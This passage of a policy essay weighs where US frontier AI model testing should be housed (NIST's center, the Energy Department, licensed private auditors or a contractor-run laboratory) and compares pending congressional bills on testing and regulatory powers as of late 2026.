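The strongest argument for using the Energy Department concerns in-depth tests that require a model's weights, because whoever holds the weights has to protect them from foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one version of Llama 3.1. The difficulty is securing the site, which the proposal says should be cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by other governments. The national laboratories would handle less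 sensitive work. The proposal estimates that an enlarged center, including this site, would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

An Energy Department weapons laboratory would probably publish less than NIST. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer, so it would be testing its own partners. The NSA has a more serious conflict of interest, because its hackers may be able to use a flaw that a model finds. Both agencies already lend experts to the center's taskforce, which provides some of the benefit of their expertise without making either the developers' main contact.

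### Auditors whom the developer pays

Under a licensing system, private firms could do the testing. The government would license qualified firms, the developer would hire one, and the government could revoke the license of a firm that did poor work. Several American bills call such firms *independent verification organizations*.

Private firms can pay market salaries and hire more people when demand rises, but hardly any could do this testing today. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's proposed audits, notes that the plan depends on an industry that someone would have to build from scratch. Khan thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent.

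An auditor may also be reluctant to anger the client who pays it. After Enron collapsed, Congress addressed this problem in company accounting by creating a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies, who are still paid by the companies they audit. An AI licensing agency would need enough experts to repeat some of the auditors' work, so the government would still need competent testers of its own if it outsourced the tests.

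Developers have objections too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a warning from NetChoice, a technology industry group, that one bill's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. A government tester would see the same secrets, but a private auditor might also work for a competitor.

### A laboratory outside the civil service

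A *federally funded research and development center* is a laboratory that a university, company or nonprofit runs under a long-term contract for a government agency. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is an example. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a center for AI that the Commerce Department would sponsor.

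The main attraction of a contractor is that it can pay more than the civil service. According to the proposal, new PhDs who join an AI company often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A contractor can also offer the freedom to publish, which some researchers value enough to leave industry for much lower university salaries.

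The Federation of American Scientists describes a prototype and a full version. The prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has a staff of about 700 and costs about $130 million a year. Neither would be quick to set up. The government announced its plan for a cybersecurity research center in April 2013 and did not award the contract until September 2014.

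Experts cited in the proposal say these laboratories work best when the agency chooses the goal and lets the scientists choose the method. That would give testers only partial protection from officials who wanted a different result, because the agency still controls the contract. The Energy Department increased its oversight of its own laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and critics then complained of micromanagement.

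A new laboratory would have no more right to access a developer's model than the center has. It would also need a sponsor able to judge its work, and the proposal gives that job to an expanded center. The laboratory would therefore add to the center's abilities without replacing it.

### The proposals in Congress

The bills differ mainly in who would do the testing and what the government could do with a bad result.

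| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The center, still in NIST | Nothing new | The House Science Committee considered it in June |
| Great American AI Act | Private auditors licensed by the center, which would leave NIST | Impose civil penalties | Discussion draft of June 2; its sponsors moved on to narrower bills |
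| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | Keep untested models off the market | Senate bill, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Block dangerous models | Introduced on July 23; one sponsor has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | Refuse approval for release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block release and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft of December 2 |

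The AI Security and Innovation Act, the most modest of the bills, would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million for it. It would also order a study of whether to move the center to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department, and whether to give it more powers and money. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor as of September 17.

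Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer, it would have authorized $100 million for the center and moved it out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department. Large developers would have needed a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations. The penalty would have been $1 million per violation.

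The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, which turned most Democrats against it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license auditors and receive incident reports. This official would have 180 days to write the main rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The rules would give auditors a common set of requirements to check against, which the White House accord does not provide.

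The July bill defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says a model's development or deployment could be suspended. The bill would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

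The July bill does not mention the center. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new Under Secretary alone. The president appoints the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. An official with power over the whole industry would therefore owe the job to one politician, much as the center's head does now.

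*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

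Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act. Under the act, evaluators would work inside the companies and test a model before anyone, including the developer's own staff, used it. This would close the gap left by tests that begin only when a release is near. The center could also require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

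*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger." The emergency authority would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

These proposals go further than most existing laws on frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, which lets an official compare a company's conduct with its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that this was not enough, and asked for binding standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits.

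Developers' support for such laws is hard to judge. In June, Anthropic called for a system that could block releases. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

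None of the proposals is law. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hawley and Blumenthal were already pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Should the center leave NIST?

Critics object that the Commerce Department exists to promote business. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, War or State departments for this reason. The conflict is real, and the center's remit includes defending American companies against foreign regulation. But moving the center from NIST to another Commerce office would not remove the conflict. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would also put their regulator in Commerce. The Energy Department has its own ties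 to the developers.

Another complaint is that nobody has to act on the center's findings. This was clear in June 2026, when its tests apparently did little to guide the shutdown of Anthropic's models. The cause was the lack of a law, and moving the center to another agency would not have fixed that. The Federation of American Scientists proposes making the center's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, with the right to call emergency meetings. Congress could do this while leaving the center in NIST.

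NIST's guidance takes months or years, and critics also say that standards work is too slow for AI. But the center tested Kimi K3 and published the results in a week. A regulator would not necessarily be faster. Federal law generally requires agencies to ask for comments and give reasons before they change binding rules, as Khan notes in the commentary on OpenAI's plan. The Pentagon took more than a decade to plan outside audits of its contractors and then suspended them.

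The arguments for staying also have weaknesses. Brookings argued in 2025 that only a government agency could bring all the relevant parties together, and noted that more than 280 organizations had joined the institute's consortium. That supports using a government agency, but not necessarily this one. Developers trust the center enough to give it unreleased models, but they have also given them to UK AISI.

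NIST's technical culture is harder to replace. Transformer describes the center's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, so at least some of this expertise came from outside NIST and could move with the center. But the center developed its statistical methods with another NIST laboratory, whose scientists would stay at NIST if the center moved.

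International standing is a weaker reason to keep the center at NIST than it seems. The United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 with the center's predecessor as the U.S. member, and Britain's institute became influential without being a standards agency. NIST's reputation matters more in formal standards bodies, where its staff have worked for decades.

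The best practical argument against moving the center is that a move would take time. The center already has staff who know how to test frontier models, and agreements with five developers. The two oldest agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, stayed in place when the center was given a new name and remit in 2025, so all five might well survive a move. But it would be hard to reorganize a small staff without interrupting the testing, and in November the center had no permanent head. Most of what its critics want would come from new legal duties, more money and protection for its leaders, all of which Congress could provide without moving the center.

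### NIST's methods and another body's power

Congress could also leave the testing with the center and give a regulator the power to act on the results. The center would write the procedure, choose and update the secret tasks, run the tests and report each result with its margin of error. The regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable and what to do about a result. NIST and the Election Assistance Commission divide the work on voting machines in roughly this way.

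The law would have to require the regulator to use the center's findings. Otherwise NIST could prepare standards that the regulator declines to adopt, as happened with the smart grid. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement and never mentions the center, so the new Under Secretary could build a second set of methods or rely entirely on the auditors. The regulator would also need its own technical staff, because an official who cannot understand a test result may defer to whoever explains it most confidently.

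Cooperation is the hardest part to preserve. Congress could not just copy the rule that bars regulators from using what companies tell NIST for the Cybersecurity Framework, because the regulator would need the test results. It could let the regulator see the scores and the evidence behind them, while protecting what a developer's engineers volunteer in ordinary technical discussions. The engineers could then tell the center about a suspected weakness without giving the regulator an admission to use against the company. The regulator could still act if the tests confirmed the weakness.

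The separation would also be weak if both bodies answered to the Secretary of Commerce, who could press the center for a convenient result and then have the regulator act on it. An independent commission would be harder to direct. But the voting machine commission went more than four years without enough members to adopt new guidelines, and a commission with the same problem could not stop a dangerous model. Congress would need to name an official who could act in an emergency while the commission had too few members to act.
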